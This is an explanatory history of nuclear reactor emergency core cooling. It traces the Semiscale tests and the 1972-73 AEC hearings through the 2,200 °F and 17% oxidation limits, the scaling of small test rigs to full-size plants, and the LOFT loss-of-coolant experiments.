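At the AEC's test site in Idaho, a contractor built a small model of a reactor's whole cooling system, called Semiscale, partly to prepare for LOFT. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, one-sixteenth the length of a real one. In four tests in November and December 1970, the team let the cooling water escape through a simulated break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept this water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break. The contractor reported in February 1971 that the emergency water had provided "little or no cooling".

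There were good reasons to blame the apparatus. Semiscale had only one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so emergency water in a real plant could reach the vessel by routes the model lacked. Small vessels also have more hot wall per litre of water, so more of the water boils on its way down.

But the computer programs used to analyse emergency cooling had not predicted the result. If they could not predict what happened in a simple rig, there was less reason to trust them for a full-size reactor. One of the scientists told a reporter that they were fairly sure they could flood a real core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". This seems the fairest reading of the evidence available in 1971. The tests showed that an important part of the argument for real systems was unproven, not that those systems would fail. How much water would bypass a real core remained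 uncertain until German engineers tested it at full scale in the 1980s.

At about the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another AEC laboratory, found two problems with the cladding. Manufacturers' tests had suggested that hot rods would swell by no more than 60%, but Oak Ridge saw swelling of more than 100%, enough to block the flow of water between the rods. Manufacturers also said cladding would survive up to 2,700 °F (about 1,480 °C). Oak Ridge found that it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F, or 35 minutes at 1,950 °F. Brittle rods might shatter when the cold water arrived, leaving a heap of debris that water could not cool.

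The AEC set up a second task force, led by Stephen Hanauer, and tried to keep the findings private. When Hanauer learned that the Semiscale model had been taken apart and that there was no money to rebuild it, he asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" The *Washington Post* broke the story in May 1971. In June, with more than fifty licence applications under review, the AEC issued interim criteria without waiting for the task force's final report. The criteria limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300 °F and required manufacturers to assume that all emergency water injected during blowdown would be lost.

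### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, attacked the interim criteria while opposing a licence for the Pilgrim plant near Boston. Opponents of other plants raised the same issue. To avoid arguing it separately in every case, the AEC announced a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

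*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the parties to the hearing as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the UCS as its technical arm. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. According to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety, the proceedings took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

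Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, questioned witnesses for the coalition, and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did most of the technical analysis. They argued that the AEC based its reactor licensing on simplified computer programs that experiments had not confirmed. The programs assumed that the rods would keep their shape and spacing, which the Oak Ridge results contradicted. Kendall used the laboratory's data to estimate that about 85% of the rods could swell enough to block 70% to 100% of the channels beside them. Oak Ridge staff checked his use of the data and found it correct, within the limits of the data's accuracy. Ford and Kendall concluded that the AEC had no sound basis for licensing water-cooled reactors.

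The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own experts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the UCS, draws on the hearing record and on internal memos that the AEC released under threat of a lawsuit. Before the interim criteria came out, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that analysed cooling systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had warned that the calculations could not provide a clear basis for licensing. Colmar told the hearing that the criteria were "a triumph of hope over reason".

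Norman Lauben, a member of Hanauer's task force, testified that a 20% change in one variable, which others considered within measurement uncertainty, might turn an acceptable result into a core melt. Hanauer thought the criteria were cautious enough, but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist whose cladding experiments the AEC had stopped funding, read out the names of 28 specialists who he said shared his reservations.

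Another witness, the manager of the Idaho safety programme, said that AEC headquarters had inhibited open discussion in his laboratory's reports. His employer had removed almost all discussion of what the Semiscale results might mean for real plants. Alvin Weinberg, then still director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations" that no one had checked against full-scale experiments.

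Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor research, defended the criteria. He insisted that no important data were missing, but could not name FLECHT, the main experimental source on reflood cooling. When Ford asked whether he had heard of it, Shaw said he thought he had started it.

The industry replied that the analysis already contained many pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that the largest pipe would instantly break in two, and the regulatory staff treated every rod as equally hot. According to Walker, an industry spokesman had complained as early as 1968 that pipes do not break that way. In their closing statements, three of the four manufacturers asked the AEC to relax the interim criteria, and General Electric said it could accept them if they became no stricter. The manufacturers were probably right that such an accident was very unlikely, but that did not answer the laboratory staff,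 who were disputing how the emergency system would perform if one happened.

The AEC continued licensing plants while the hearing was under way. In autumn 1972 it told local boards to set the cooling issue aside and proceed with seventeen plants. Pilgrim had received its licence that September. The UCS challenged the decision in a federal appeals court, which rejected all ten of its objections (McGowan, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission*).

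The dissenters had more effect on research. In 1973 the AEC took safety research on water-cooled reactors away from Shaw's division and greatly expanded that research. The next year, Congress split the agency, separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

### The limits the AEC chose

The AEC issued its final rule on 28 December 1973, largely following its regulatory staff's proposals. Under the rule, codified as 10 CFR 50.46, the calculated peak cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The rule also limits hydrogen production to 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the operator must be able to keep cooling it for as long as its radioactivity requires.

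The temperature and oxidation limits both come from the same reaction:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂ + heat

The reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter, and its own heat can make it run away. The rules calculate its rate with an equation that two Argonne chemists, Baker and Just, published in 1962:

w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × e^(−45,500/(1.987T))

where w is the zirconium consumed in milligrams per square centimetre, t the time in seconds and T the temperature in kelvin. For cladding 0.57 millimetres thick, oxidising only on the outside, it takes about 11 minutes at 2,200 °F to consume 17% of the metal. At the 2,700 °F that manufacturers had favoured, it takes less than one.

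The equation also helps explain why one oxidation limit can cover many different accidents. Oak Ridge had found that two minutes at 2,500 °F or 35 minutes at 1,950 °F caused brittleness. These two exposures consume similar shares of this cladding, about 16% and 14% respectively.

The final limits relied on further Oak Ridge experiments, in which researchers crushed rings cut from oxidised cladding. The rings could still bend a little at up to about 17% oxidation, but only if they had not been heated much above 2,200 °F. The rule needs a temperature limit as well as an oxidation limit because, above that temperature, more oxygen dissolves into the remaining metal and makes it brittle even under a thin oxide layer.

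A companion rule, Appendix K, prescribes how to calculate the accident. Where the physics was uncertain, the AEC chose an assumption meant to make the result worse:

| Part of the calculation | Required assumption |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | 102% of the licensed level |
| Decay heat | 20% above the 1971 standard values |
| Emergency water injected while steam can sweep it away | All of it is lost, if the break is in an inlet pipe |
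| Rods that dry out during blowdown | Normal boiling does not resume until blowdown ends |
| Reflood slower than one inch per second | Only steam cools the rods, without help from droplets |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure occurs |

If the calculated temperature stays below 2,200 °F with all these penalties, the plant should stay cooler in a real accident. The approach let the AEC license reactors before it understood every detail, and the later LOFT experiments supported the view that the calculations were pessimistic. But the penalties cover only problems that someone has thought of, and SPERT-I's trapped water and Semiscale's lost water had surprised the people running the tests. The method also hides the size of the safety margin, as the Idaho scientist complained in 1971. Since 1988 the NRC has also accepted best-estimate calculations if the applicant accounts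 for their uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits.

### The rules in 2026

The limits of 2,200 °F and 17% are still in force. In July 2025 the NRC rejected a petition to replace them with limits on the share of rods that may burst, set at 1% in a small-break accident and 10% in a large-break one (Federal Register, 2025).

Newer fuels have nevertheless exposed gaps in the 1973 rule. Hydrogen, which made used cladding brittle in the CABRI and NSRR tests, can also make it brittle in a loss-of-coolant accident, well before 17% of the metal has oxidised. Heavily used pellets can break into fragments, which may escape if a swollen rod bursts. Both problems matter more than in 1973 because power companies want fuel that contains more uranium-235 and stays in the reactor longer.

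In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed an optional alternative to the existing rule. The alternative would introduce new criteria for brittle cladding and require plants using it to show that fuel remains coolable even if it has escaped from the rods. It would also divide pipe breaks by size. The present design requirements would still apply to smaller breaks. For larger ones, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, plants would still have to show that they could cope, but they could use best-estimate calculations without assuming that one piece of equipment also fails or that outside power is lost. They could also count on ordinary equipment not built to safety standards.

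The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the same presidential order.

The new dividing line would partly support the industry's old argument that the largest breaks are too unlikely to dominate the design. The NRC started from the break size expected about once in 100,000 reactor-years, then increased it to allow for uncertainty. It asked a panel of experts to estimate the frequency because the data and models were insufficient. Operating experience is still far too short to check such a low rate.

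## How results from small test rigs are carried over to full-size reactors

In the Semiscale tests, the emergency water missed the core, and engineers could not agree how much the apparatus had caused this. The same doubt applies to nearly every cooling experiment, because the rigs hold only a small fraction of the water in a power station. A scaling distortion is a difference in behavior between a small rig and the full-size plant that results from the rig's size. Every small rig has some, so designers have to decide which ones they can accept.

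### Why a reactor cannot simply be shrunk

NEA's *A state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (2017), a survey by specialists working for the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, illustrates the difficulty with a water tank that has a hole in the bottom. Suppose every dimension shrinks by the same ratio l. The volume falls by l³ and the area of the hole by l². The speed of the escaping water depends on the square root of its depth, so it falls by only l^½. The draining time therefore changes by

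l³/(l² × l^½) = l^½

A one-tenth-scale model of a reactor empties in about a third of the time the full-size reactor takes. But it loses its stored heat through its surface about ten times as fast, because stored heat scales with the cube of length and surface area only with the square. Events that happen together in the plant therefore happen at different times in the model. A designer can restore the original draining time by making the hole even smaller, but this doesn't correct the heat loss.

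Boiling is also hard to scale down because the size of steam bubbles depends on surface tension, gravity and density, and hardly at all on the pipe around them. In a narrow vertical pipe, bubbles merge into long slugs that fill it. According to NEA, slugs cannot persist in pipes wider than about 32 to 40 times the length √(σ/gΔρ), where σ is surface tension, g is gravity and Δρ is the difference in density between water and steam. For water boiling at atmospheric pressure, this length is 2.5 millimetres, so the limit is 8 to 10 centimetres. The main pipes of a large reactor are about 75 centimetres across.

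### Full height and a narrow cross-section

Most large rigs avoid the worst of these problems by keeping the plant's full height and shrinking only its width. Engineers call the method power-to-volume scaling, because they reduce the heating power by the same factor as the volume of water. Two equations show why it works. If M is the mass of water in the system and E its energy, then

dM/dt = flow in − flow out

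dE/dt = heating power + energy carried in − energy carried out

If the volume, mass, energy, heating power and every flow are divided by 48, both equations still hold and events take the same time as in the plant. Each kilogram of water receives the same heat at the same moment, so the pressure should follow the same curve. A break with 1/48 of the area lets out 1/48 of the flow, because the flow through each square centimetre depends on the pressure and temperature, which match the plant's. Building the rig at full height also preserves the height of the water columns whose weight drives natural circulation. The heater rods can have the same length, thickness and spacing as real fuel rods, because the rig just has fewer of them.

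The price is a tall, thin machine. If a pipe keeps its length but holds 1/48 of the water, its diameter must shrink by √48, or 6.9. A 75-centimetre pipe becomes one of 10.8 centimetres. The wall area per unit of water is 4/D for a pipe of diameter D, so it rises from 5.3 to 37 square metres per cubic metre. Friction grows too. The pressure lost along a pipe is roughly

Δp = f × (L/D) × ρv²/2

where f is a friction factor, L the length, ρ the density and v the speed. At the same speed, the narrower pipe loses about seven times as much pressure.

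The extra wall distorts an accident in two opposite ways. Hot metal gives heat to the water, which keeps the pressure up, while heat escaping to the room brings it down. In a slow accident with a small break, the heat loss can have the larger effect, and the emergency pumps may start earlier than they would in a plant. Semiscale's operators tried raising the core power to make up for the loss, but this can create extra steam in the core. They later wrapped the pipes in heaters instead.

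In experiments in the 1970s, hot walls delayed the emergency water by about 10 seconds in Semiscale, but by only 0.5 to 1 second in LOFT. The ratio of length to diameter was about 24 in Semiscale and 4.5 in LOFT, compared with 3 in a typical plant.

Some designers reduce the height as well, which allows a wider rig. Water in natural circulation then moves more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the height, but it travels a shorter distance, so the accident runs faster than in the plant. PUMA, a quarter-height rig at Purdue University, could run a 16-hour accident in eight hours.

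### Dimensionless numbers and expert rankings

To decide which distortions to accept, engineers compare ratios of competing effects in the rig and the plant. The Froude number, v/√(gD), measures a fluid's inertia relative to gravity, where v is the fluid's speed, g is gravitational acceleration and D is the pipe's diameter. It largely determines whether steam and water in a horizontal pipe flow in separate layers. The Reynolds number, vD/ν, measures inertia relative to the fluid's viscosity, ν. If both numbers match the plant's, the flow should look similar.

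A small rig that uses the same fluid as the plant cannot match both the plant's Froude number and its Reynolds number, because in a narrower pipe the first requires a lower speed and the second a higher one. Designers usually match the Froude number in the main horizontal pipes. For a rig of 1/48 volume, they divide the pipe diameter by 48^0.4, or 4.7, instead of the 6.9 that would keep the water at its plant speed. The resulting pipe is 16 centimetres wide, the water moves at just under half its speed in the plant, and the Reynolds number is about a tenth of the plant's. Because the flow is still turbulent, the lower Reynolds number does less harm than a mismatched Froude number, which could produce the wrong arrangement of steam and water.

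A reactor has hundreds of such trade-offs. In 1991 Novak Zuber and colleagues, working for the NRC, published a procedure for handling them called hierarchical two-tiered scaling. The analyst first divides the plant into components, then into water and steam, and finally into individual processes such as heat leaving a wall. Each process gets a number

Π = (jA/ψV) × τ

Here j is the rate of transfer through each square metre, A the area it crosses, ψ the amount of the transferred quantity (such as energy) in each cubic metre, V the volume and τ the time that fluid takes to pass through. A large Π means that the process changes the fluid a great deal in the time available. The analyst works down from the whole system to find the processes with large values, then works up from the detailed physics of those few. The distortion is

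D = (Π_plant − Π_rig)/Π_plant

For heat from the walls of the 1/48 rig, the ratio of surface area to volume (A/V) is 6.9 times too high. If the other terms match, the distortion D is −5.9, or −590%. Whether this matters depends on the size of Π, which measures how strongly a process affects the system. A process with a Π of 0.01 in the plant has a Π of 0.07 in the rig and is minor in both. If Π is 0.2 in the plant, it rises to 1.4 in the rig, and a process with a modest influence becomes dominant.

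Panels of experts help choose which processes to study by ranking each one for its effect on a result such as the peak cladding temperature. This keeps the work manageable, but a panel can't rank a process that none of its members has thought of. Zuber himself pointed out drawbacks of the rankings about twenty years later. By then he had helped develop a method that relies more on calculated rates of change.

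### The same accident in several rigs

A more direct check is to simulate the same accident in rigs of different sizes. In these counterpart tests, the teams agree on matching starting conditions, break sizes and operator actions. The main full-height rigs differ widely in volume, and all use electric heaters. Most of the figures below come from the NEA.

| Facility | Country | Volume compared with plant | Diameters shrink by about | Highest pressure | Core power |
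|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiscale Mod-3 | United States | 1:1,705 | 41 | Full | Full |
| LOBI | Italy | 1:712 | 27 | Full | Full |
| SPES | Italy | 1:427 | 21 | Full | Full |
| PKL | Germany | 1:145 | 12 | 50 bar | Decay heat |
| BETHSY | France | 1:100 | 10 | Full | Decay heat |
| LSTF | Japan | 1:48 | 7 | Full | Decay heat |
| CCTF | Japan | 1:21 | 5 | 6 bar | Decay heat |

(The diameters follow from the volumes. Designers made some pipes wider.)

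In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the LOBI, SPES, BETHSY and LSTF teams each simulated a break with an area 6% that of an inlet pipe, without high-pressure emergency pumps. In all four rigs, water in a dip in the piping blocked the steam, which pushed down the water level in the core until the upper rods dried out. The steam then pushed the water out of the dip, and the rods became wet again. The core dried out again after the accumulators emptied. Only LOBI and, to a lesser extent, BETHSY had an additional dry period before the accumulators started.

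The rigs' results differed mostly because of details of shape, such as the depth of the dip, and the differences did not follow the size of the rigs. This is good evidence that a real plant would go through the same main stages, but it does not provide a formula for the temperatures the plant would reach.

In 2011 the PKL and LSTF teams found similarly close agreement between their rigs. After a small break, operators in both rigs released steam from the steam generators to draw heat out of the reactor's cooling water. The pressure fell almost identically in the two rigs. The relation between the core exit temperature, which plant operators can see, and the hottest cladding temperature also followed a similar trend. The teams could apply that trend, but not the exact numbers, to real plants.

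Four test rigs also gave conflicting results for an emergency procedure. If a plant loses all the water supply to its steam generators, the operators can release the pressure in the generators and pump in cold water from a low-pressure source. In SPES, PKL and LSTF, this water reached the bottom of the steam generators in about 100 seconds or less and restored cooling. In LOBI it took more than 600 seconds, although computer codes had predicted that it would arrive almost at once. The water had to run down a narrow ring-shaped gap between hot walls, where some of it boiled and the steam held back the rest. The core passed 700 °C, and the team had to take further measures.

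NEA considers LOBI's delay unrepresentative of a real plant because the rig's gap was too narrow and the metal around it too heavy. But the three rigs that worked also differed from a plant, since they carried the water down through separate outside pipes, so the three-to-one result is weak evidence of how a plant would behave. Some plants already rely on this procedure, but in 2017 NEA still knew of no comprehensive demonstration that the codes could simulate it.

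Using electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel also distorts test results. A nuclear fuel rod has a thin gap between pellet and cladding, so water can cool the cladding quickly while the pellet stays hot. The solid heaters in Semiscale had no such gap. *Comparison of Nuclear and Electric Heater Rod Responses* (Tolman, Driskell and Carboneau, 1981) compared a LOFT experiment with its Semiscale counterpart. The nuclear rods cooled early in the accident while the electric ones stayed hot, so the Semiscale test made the accident look worse than it was. The paper concluded that small electric rigs could not show how a nuclear core behaves in the first 10 to 20 seconds.

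### A full-size vessel in Germany

None of these rigs could show how much emergency water would bypass the core of a real plant. The amount depends on how steam and water are distributed across the wide gap around the core, and in narrow rigs the flow is almost one-dimensional. Researchers considered building a single full-scale facility with a heated core, but found it too expensive and technically impractical.

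*Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) describes how Germany, Japan and the United States divided the work in a programme that lasted about 15 years and cost roughly $500 million. Japan built two rigs with heated cores, at about a twentieth of full size. The United States supplied instruments and the TRAC computer code. Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF), which had a full-size reactor vessel 4.9 metres across and four full-size loops, but no heated core. Simulators stood in for the pumps and steam generators, and pipes fed steam and water into the space where the core would be. The gap around this space was 25 centimetres wide, compared with about 6 centimetres in Japan's Cylindrical Core Test Facility (CCTF).

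In the tests, most of the water injected near the broken pipe went straight out of the break. But water from the two inlets farthest away ran down the other side of the vessel, where the upward flow of steam was weaker. *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*, a July 1990 letter from Beckjord, the NRC's research director, reports that water began reaching the bottom of the vessel at about 90% of the injection rate once the pressure had fallen to between 8 and 11 bar, while blowdown was still under way. The water filled the bottom of the vessel in about 16 seconds, finishing about 5 seconds after blowdown ended. Damerell and Simons put the refill slightly earlier and estimate that it may prevent 100 °C of heating.

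Some smaller rigs had given much less favorable results than UPTF. In CCTF, refill did not begin until the vessel had lost all its excess pressure, and there were no noticeable differences between the inlets. Engineers had also derived two formulas from tests on a one-fifth-scale vessel. For the conditions of one UPTF test, the first formula predicted that no water would reach the bottom, and the second predicted only a tenth of the measured amount. But LOFT, with about a fiftieth of a plant's volume, tended to agree with UPTF, so a larger rig was not always a better guide.

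Beckjord concluded that all questions about bypass had been resolved. The evidence supports that view for plants that inject water into the inlet pipes. The 1973 rule, which assumed that all water injected during this period was lost, was clearly pessimistic, and Semiscale's loss of about 90% was mainly due to its size and shape. UPTF was also imperfect, but its imperfections had opposite effects. Its walls gave off only a fifth to a third as much heat as a real vessel's, which helped the water flow down. Its injection rate of 500 kilograms of water a second, below the 700 to 970 that American plants would inject, made it harder for the water to flow down.

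In UPTF tests of designs that inject water straight into the gap, much of that water bypassed the core unless valves let steam escape from above the core. At full size, faster steam near the break also carried away more water during reflood than in small rigs, which lowered the level in the gap by up to a metre. Safety analyses had usually assumed a full gap. Correcting for the lower level raised the cladding temperature slightly, by about 15 °C.

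### Relying on computer codes at full size

Engineers usually use a rig's measurements to check a system code, then use the code to calculate how a full-size plant would behave, rather than applying the measurements directly to the plant. *Scaling in nuclear reactor system thermal-hydraulics*, a survey from the University of Pisa, traces the resulting "scaling controversy" to the lack of measurements from accidents in real reactors.

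The computer codes used to predict reactor behaviour also depend on small experiments. Besides conservation laws, they contain formulas fitted to experimental data, such as those for friction between steam and water. Many of those data came from steady flows in narrow pipes, often with air and water at low pressure, whereas an accident involves rapidly changing flows of steam and water in wide pipes. The NEA reports that no relevant data exist on when waves turn into slugs in horizontal pipes as wide and as highly pressurised as a reactor's.

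Defenders reply that the codes do about equally well on rigs of different sizes. Mascari (2024), a journal paper based on NEA's survey, repeats the survey's finding that the codes' accuracy "may not depend upon the scale". One method extends the codes' errors on rigs to the plant if those errors look random and show no trend with size. Analysts also run the plant's computer model under the scaled conditions of a rig test to see whether it reproduces the same events.

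Results from small rigs are reasonable evidence for a full-size reactor as long as the physics stays the same, but the difference in size is large. The four rigs in the 6% break tests differed in volume by a factor of 15, and a plant is 48 times larger than the largest of them. Predictions can be wrong at full size, as they were for bypass, in which emergency cooling water escapes through the break instead of reaching the bottom of the vessel. In one UPTF run, 47% of the water reached the bottom, while the version of the TRAC computer code then in use predicted 24%. An earlier version had also predicted too little for a 2/15-scale vessel, according to *Comparison of TRAC-PD2 calculations to emergency-core-coolant bypass data*. A revised version gave about 47%, but those calculations were made after the test, so they are weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

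Analysts often estimate the uncertainty in a prediction for a full-size reactor by running the simulation code 59 times, drawing every uncertain input at random. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the highest temperature from the runs is an upper limit on that percentile with 95% confidence. This limit covers only the errors that the analysts included. If the code omits an effect that occurs only in a wide vessel, all 59 runs omit it, and the statistics cannot correct for it.

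### Passive plants and small modular reactors

Good scaling matters even more for newer designs, because many of them cool the core without pumps. They rely on hot water rising, cold water sinking, and tanks draining by gravity. NEA's *Status Report on Reliability of Thermal-Hydraulic Passive Systems* (2024) warns that these weak forces may not set up a stable flow under accident conditions. A density difference of 100 kilograms per cubic metre over a height of 10 metres produces a driving pressure of only about a tenth of a bar, whereas a large reactor pump provides several bar. An error in estimating friction that hardly matters in a pumped system could therefore halve the flow in a passive one.

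Westinghouse tested its passive AP600 design in two different rigs. SPES-2 in Italy had full height and pressure, which suited the early part of an accident. APEX, at Oregon State University, was a quarter of the height and ran at low pressure, so it suited the long period of gravity cooling afterwards. APEX's designers used Zuber's scaling method. The later AP1000 has a similar layout but produces about three-quarters more heat. Westinghouse reused much of the AP600 evidence for it, and Oregon State gave APEX a more powerful core to test the new conditions.

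Some passive equipment is small enough to test at full size. For a proposed American boiling water reactor, engineers tested full-scale condensers in Italy and studied the whole system in smaller rigs. The system tests matter because steam from the reactor heats the containment, and the containment in turn affects how well the reactor cools. In older plants, engineers could study the reactor and containment separately.

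Small modular reactors, compact units meant for factory production, are closer in size to their test rigs than large reactors are, but regulators have still relied on tests in very small models when approving designs. South Korea approved its SMART reactor in July 2012 with the help of system tests in a rig with 1/1,310 of the reactor's volume. A full-height rig with 1/49 of the volume finished its commissioning tests only at the end of that year.

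*Scaling methodologies and similarity analysis for thermal hydraulics test facility development* (Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues, 2024) applies scaling methods to test rigs for water-cooled reactors of this kind. The team included an engineer from Holtec, which is developing such a reactor.

The American company NuScale used a rig at Oregon State with a third of its module's height and 1/255 of its volume, running at the plant's pressure and temperature. These ratios imply that the rig was about nine times narrower than the module, and so roughly three times as slender. It included the containment and the surrounding pool, so the team could study how they interacted with the reactor. In May 2025 the NRC approved a larger version of the design, which produces 77 megawatts of electricity per module instead of 50. NuScale's reactor has no coolant pumps even in normal operation, so engineers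 will be able to measure its natural circulation at full size when the first module starts up, but not how it behaves after a pipe breaks.

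## The LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments

Almost all the cooling rigs described so far used electric heaters in place of fuel. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was a working pressurised-water reactor whose operators could simulate a pipe break. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) notes that LOFT supplied the only data on a large pipe break from a complete cooling system with a nuclear core.

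### A reactor built to lose its coolant

In the early 1960s the AEC planned LOFT as a single destructive experiment. Its operators would drain the coolant, let the core melt and see how well the containment held the radioactivity. In May 1967, as doubts about containment grew, the AEC changed LOFT's purpose to testing emergency cooling. The team now needed a reactor that could survive repeated accidents.

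The new objectives and design took two years to settle, and most of the 1970s passed before the reactor was ready. The AEC had also made it a formal objective of the project to gain experience with the engineering standards of Milton Shaw's reactor division, so the builders of a one-off experiment had to follow rules meant for large power plants. LOFT produced no nuclear results before the emergency cooling hearings ended.

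The finished reactor produced up to 50 megawatts of heat. Its designers scaled it by volume from Trojan, a four-loop plant in Oregon, and its cooling system held 7.6 cubic metres, about 1/45 as much as Trojan's. One working loop represented three of Trojan's four. The other loop ended in two valves that represented the ends of a severed pipe and opened in about 20 milliseconds. The reactor used commercial-type fuel, but its core was 1.7 metres tall instead of 3.7, one of several compromises that Reeder and Berta describe in *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility*. Technicians had welded 186 thermocouples to the outside of 76 fuel rods, a choice that later led to a long dispute.

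The team worked up to the dangerous tests gradually. From 1976, they blew hot water out of the system with a dummy core in place, first through a half-size break and then through a full one. For the last non-nuclear run, finished by April 1978, they installed the real core but kept it shut down. They then skipped the first planned nuclear test because its power was too low to teach them much.

### The cooling that nobody predicted

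The main tests all simulated a complete break of one inlet pipe. Before each test, the operators ran the reactor long enough to build up most of the decay heat of a plant in steady use.

| Test | Date | Power (MW) | Highest measured cladding temperature | Calculated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 | December 1978 | 25 | 516 °C (789 K) | 166 °C too high on average |
| L2-3 | May 1979 | 37 | 641 °C (914 K) | About 70 °C too high, calculated after the test |
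| L2-5 | June 1982 | 36 | 804 °C (1,077 K) | 809 °C (1,082 K), calculated before the test |
| LP-LB-1 | Early 1984 | 49 | 988 °C (1,261 K) | About 60 °C too low, calculated after the test |

(The L2-2 figure compares 24 thermocouples with the forecast.)

L2-2 began as expected. The valves opened, the flow through the core reversed, and within two seconds the hottest rods had dried out and were heating quickly. But after about six seconds their temperature fell steeply, and by eight seconds the cladding throughout the core was back at the boiling point of the water. The rods later dried out again, and the emergency system reflooded the core at 55 seconds.

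The cause was a brief surplus of water in the vessel. At first, cool water poured out of the break faster than the pumps in the working loop could replace it. After about 3.5 seconds, hotter water reached the break and began to boil, which reduced the outflow because much less mass passes through an opening as a mixture of steam and water than as liquid. The pumps were still running, so for a few seconds more water entered the vessel than left it. The extra water flowed down the outer gap and up through the core at roughly a metre a second. In L2-3, according to Modro and colleagues, this surge removed more than 60% of the heat stored in the fuel.

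The computer code RELAP4 had predicted none of this. White, Grush and Keeler (1979), in *Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2*, attributed the failure mainly to an overestimate of the flow out of the break. They reduced the calculated flow and made the code switch from its formula for water to its formula for a boiling mixture at 0.25% steam by mass instead of 2%. The code then reproduced the rewetting.

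The analysts used the adjusted model to predict L2-3, but it missed the rewetting again. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports that the model's calculation of the water flows was excellent. The error was now in the formulas for heat transfer from metal to water. Replacing one of these formulas improved the match, but the analysts made that change after seeing the data.

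LOFT's managers asked for predictions before each test because a code has many adjustable parts, and a skilled analyst can usually find a setting that reproduces a known result. The success with L2-2 seemed to provide an explanation, but the next experiment, L2-3, showed that it was incomplete. Other organisations also calculated L2-3. EG&G Idaho's *Supplement to Quick Look Report L2-3* (1979) collected their results, some from best-estimate models and some from the pessimistic models used for licensing.

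### Taking the lucky cooling away

A safety case that relied on the early rewetting would be undermined if the rewetting did not happen, so the L2-5 team set out to prevent it. Reactor pumps have heavy flywheels that keep them turning for a while after the power fails. The operators switched the pumps off within a second and disconnected the flywheels, so the flow died away almost at once. They also delayed the emergency pumps to simulate a plant that had lost outside power and was waiting for its diesel generators.

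In Experiment L2-5, disconnecting the flywheels early limited the surplus water entering the vessel to about 9 kilograms, compared with 135 kilograms in a later test that kept them connected for the first 16 seconds. The hottest cladding stayed near 800 °C, about 400 °C below the licensing limit of 1,204 °C, for some 20 seconds. It then cooled as the emergency water arrived, and the whole core was wet again after 65 seconds. Adams (1982), in *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-5*, found no sign in the water that any rod had burst, although some cladding may have bent.

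The code's forecast of that peak was only 5 °C too high, but it predicted the peak at 6.6 seconds and the actual peak came at 28.5. The code also did not predict a second cooling of the upper part of the core, from above, and it predicted that the core would refill at about half the measured speed. Some of these errors must have cancelled out, so the close match in peak temperature is weak evidence that the code modeled the physics correctly.

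LP-LB-1 was harsher still. It followed British licensing assumptions, with nearly full power, no flywheels and much less emergency water. By then a group of ten countries was paying for LOFT. The cladding reached 988 °C. A calculation made before the test contained a programming error, and the corrected version underestimated the temperature by about 60 °C. A best-estimate code can underestimate temperatures in this way, which the licensing rules of 1973 tried to prevent by requiring pessimistic assumptions.

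All this fuel was lightly used. LOFT's large-break tests therefore say little about the hydrogen-embrittled cladding and crumbling pellets that now worry regulators.

### Did the thermocouples cool the rods?

A thermocouple welded to a hot fuel rod sticks out into the steam like a cooling fin. Class, Hain and Meyder (1985) warned in *Measurement of Cladding Temperatures with Loss-of-Fluid-Test Thermocouples* that such a sensor may become wet much sooner than the metal around it, and may even start the rewetting. If so, the rewetting observed in LOFT, its most important discovery, could have been an effect of the thermocouples.

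The early experiments gave critics good reason to worry. In Idaho, engineers heated a single electric rod and flooded it with water at high pressure. The rod cooled in about half the time when it had thermocouples on its surface. But this rod was a solid heater of the Semiscale type, and it lacked the gap that lets a nuclear rod's cladding cool before its pellets do.

Gottula (1984), in *Effects of cladding surface thermocouples and electrical heater rod design on quench behavior*, repeated the comparison with a heater rod that had pellets and a gap. This rod cooled from about 600 °C in less than three seconds. Adding surface thermocouples made almost no difference to the rod, but the thermocouples cooled first and so gave false readings during the rapid cooling.

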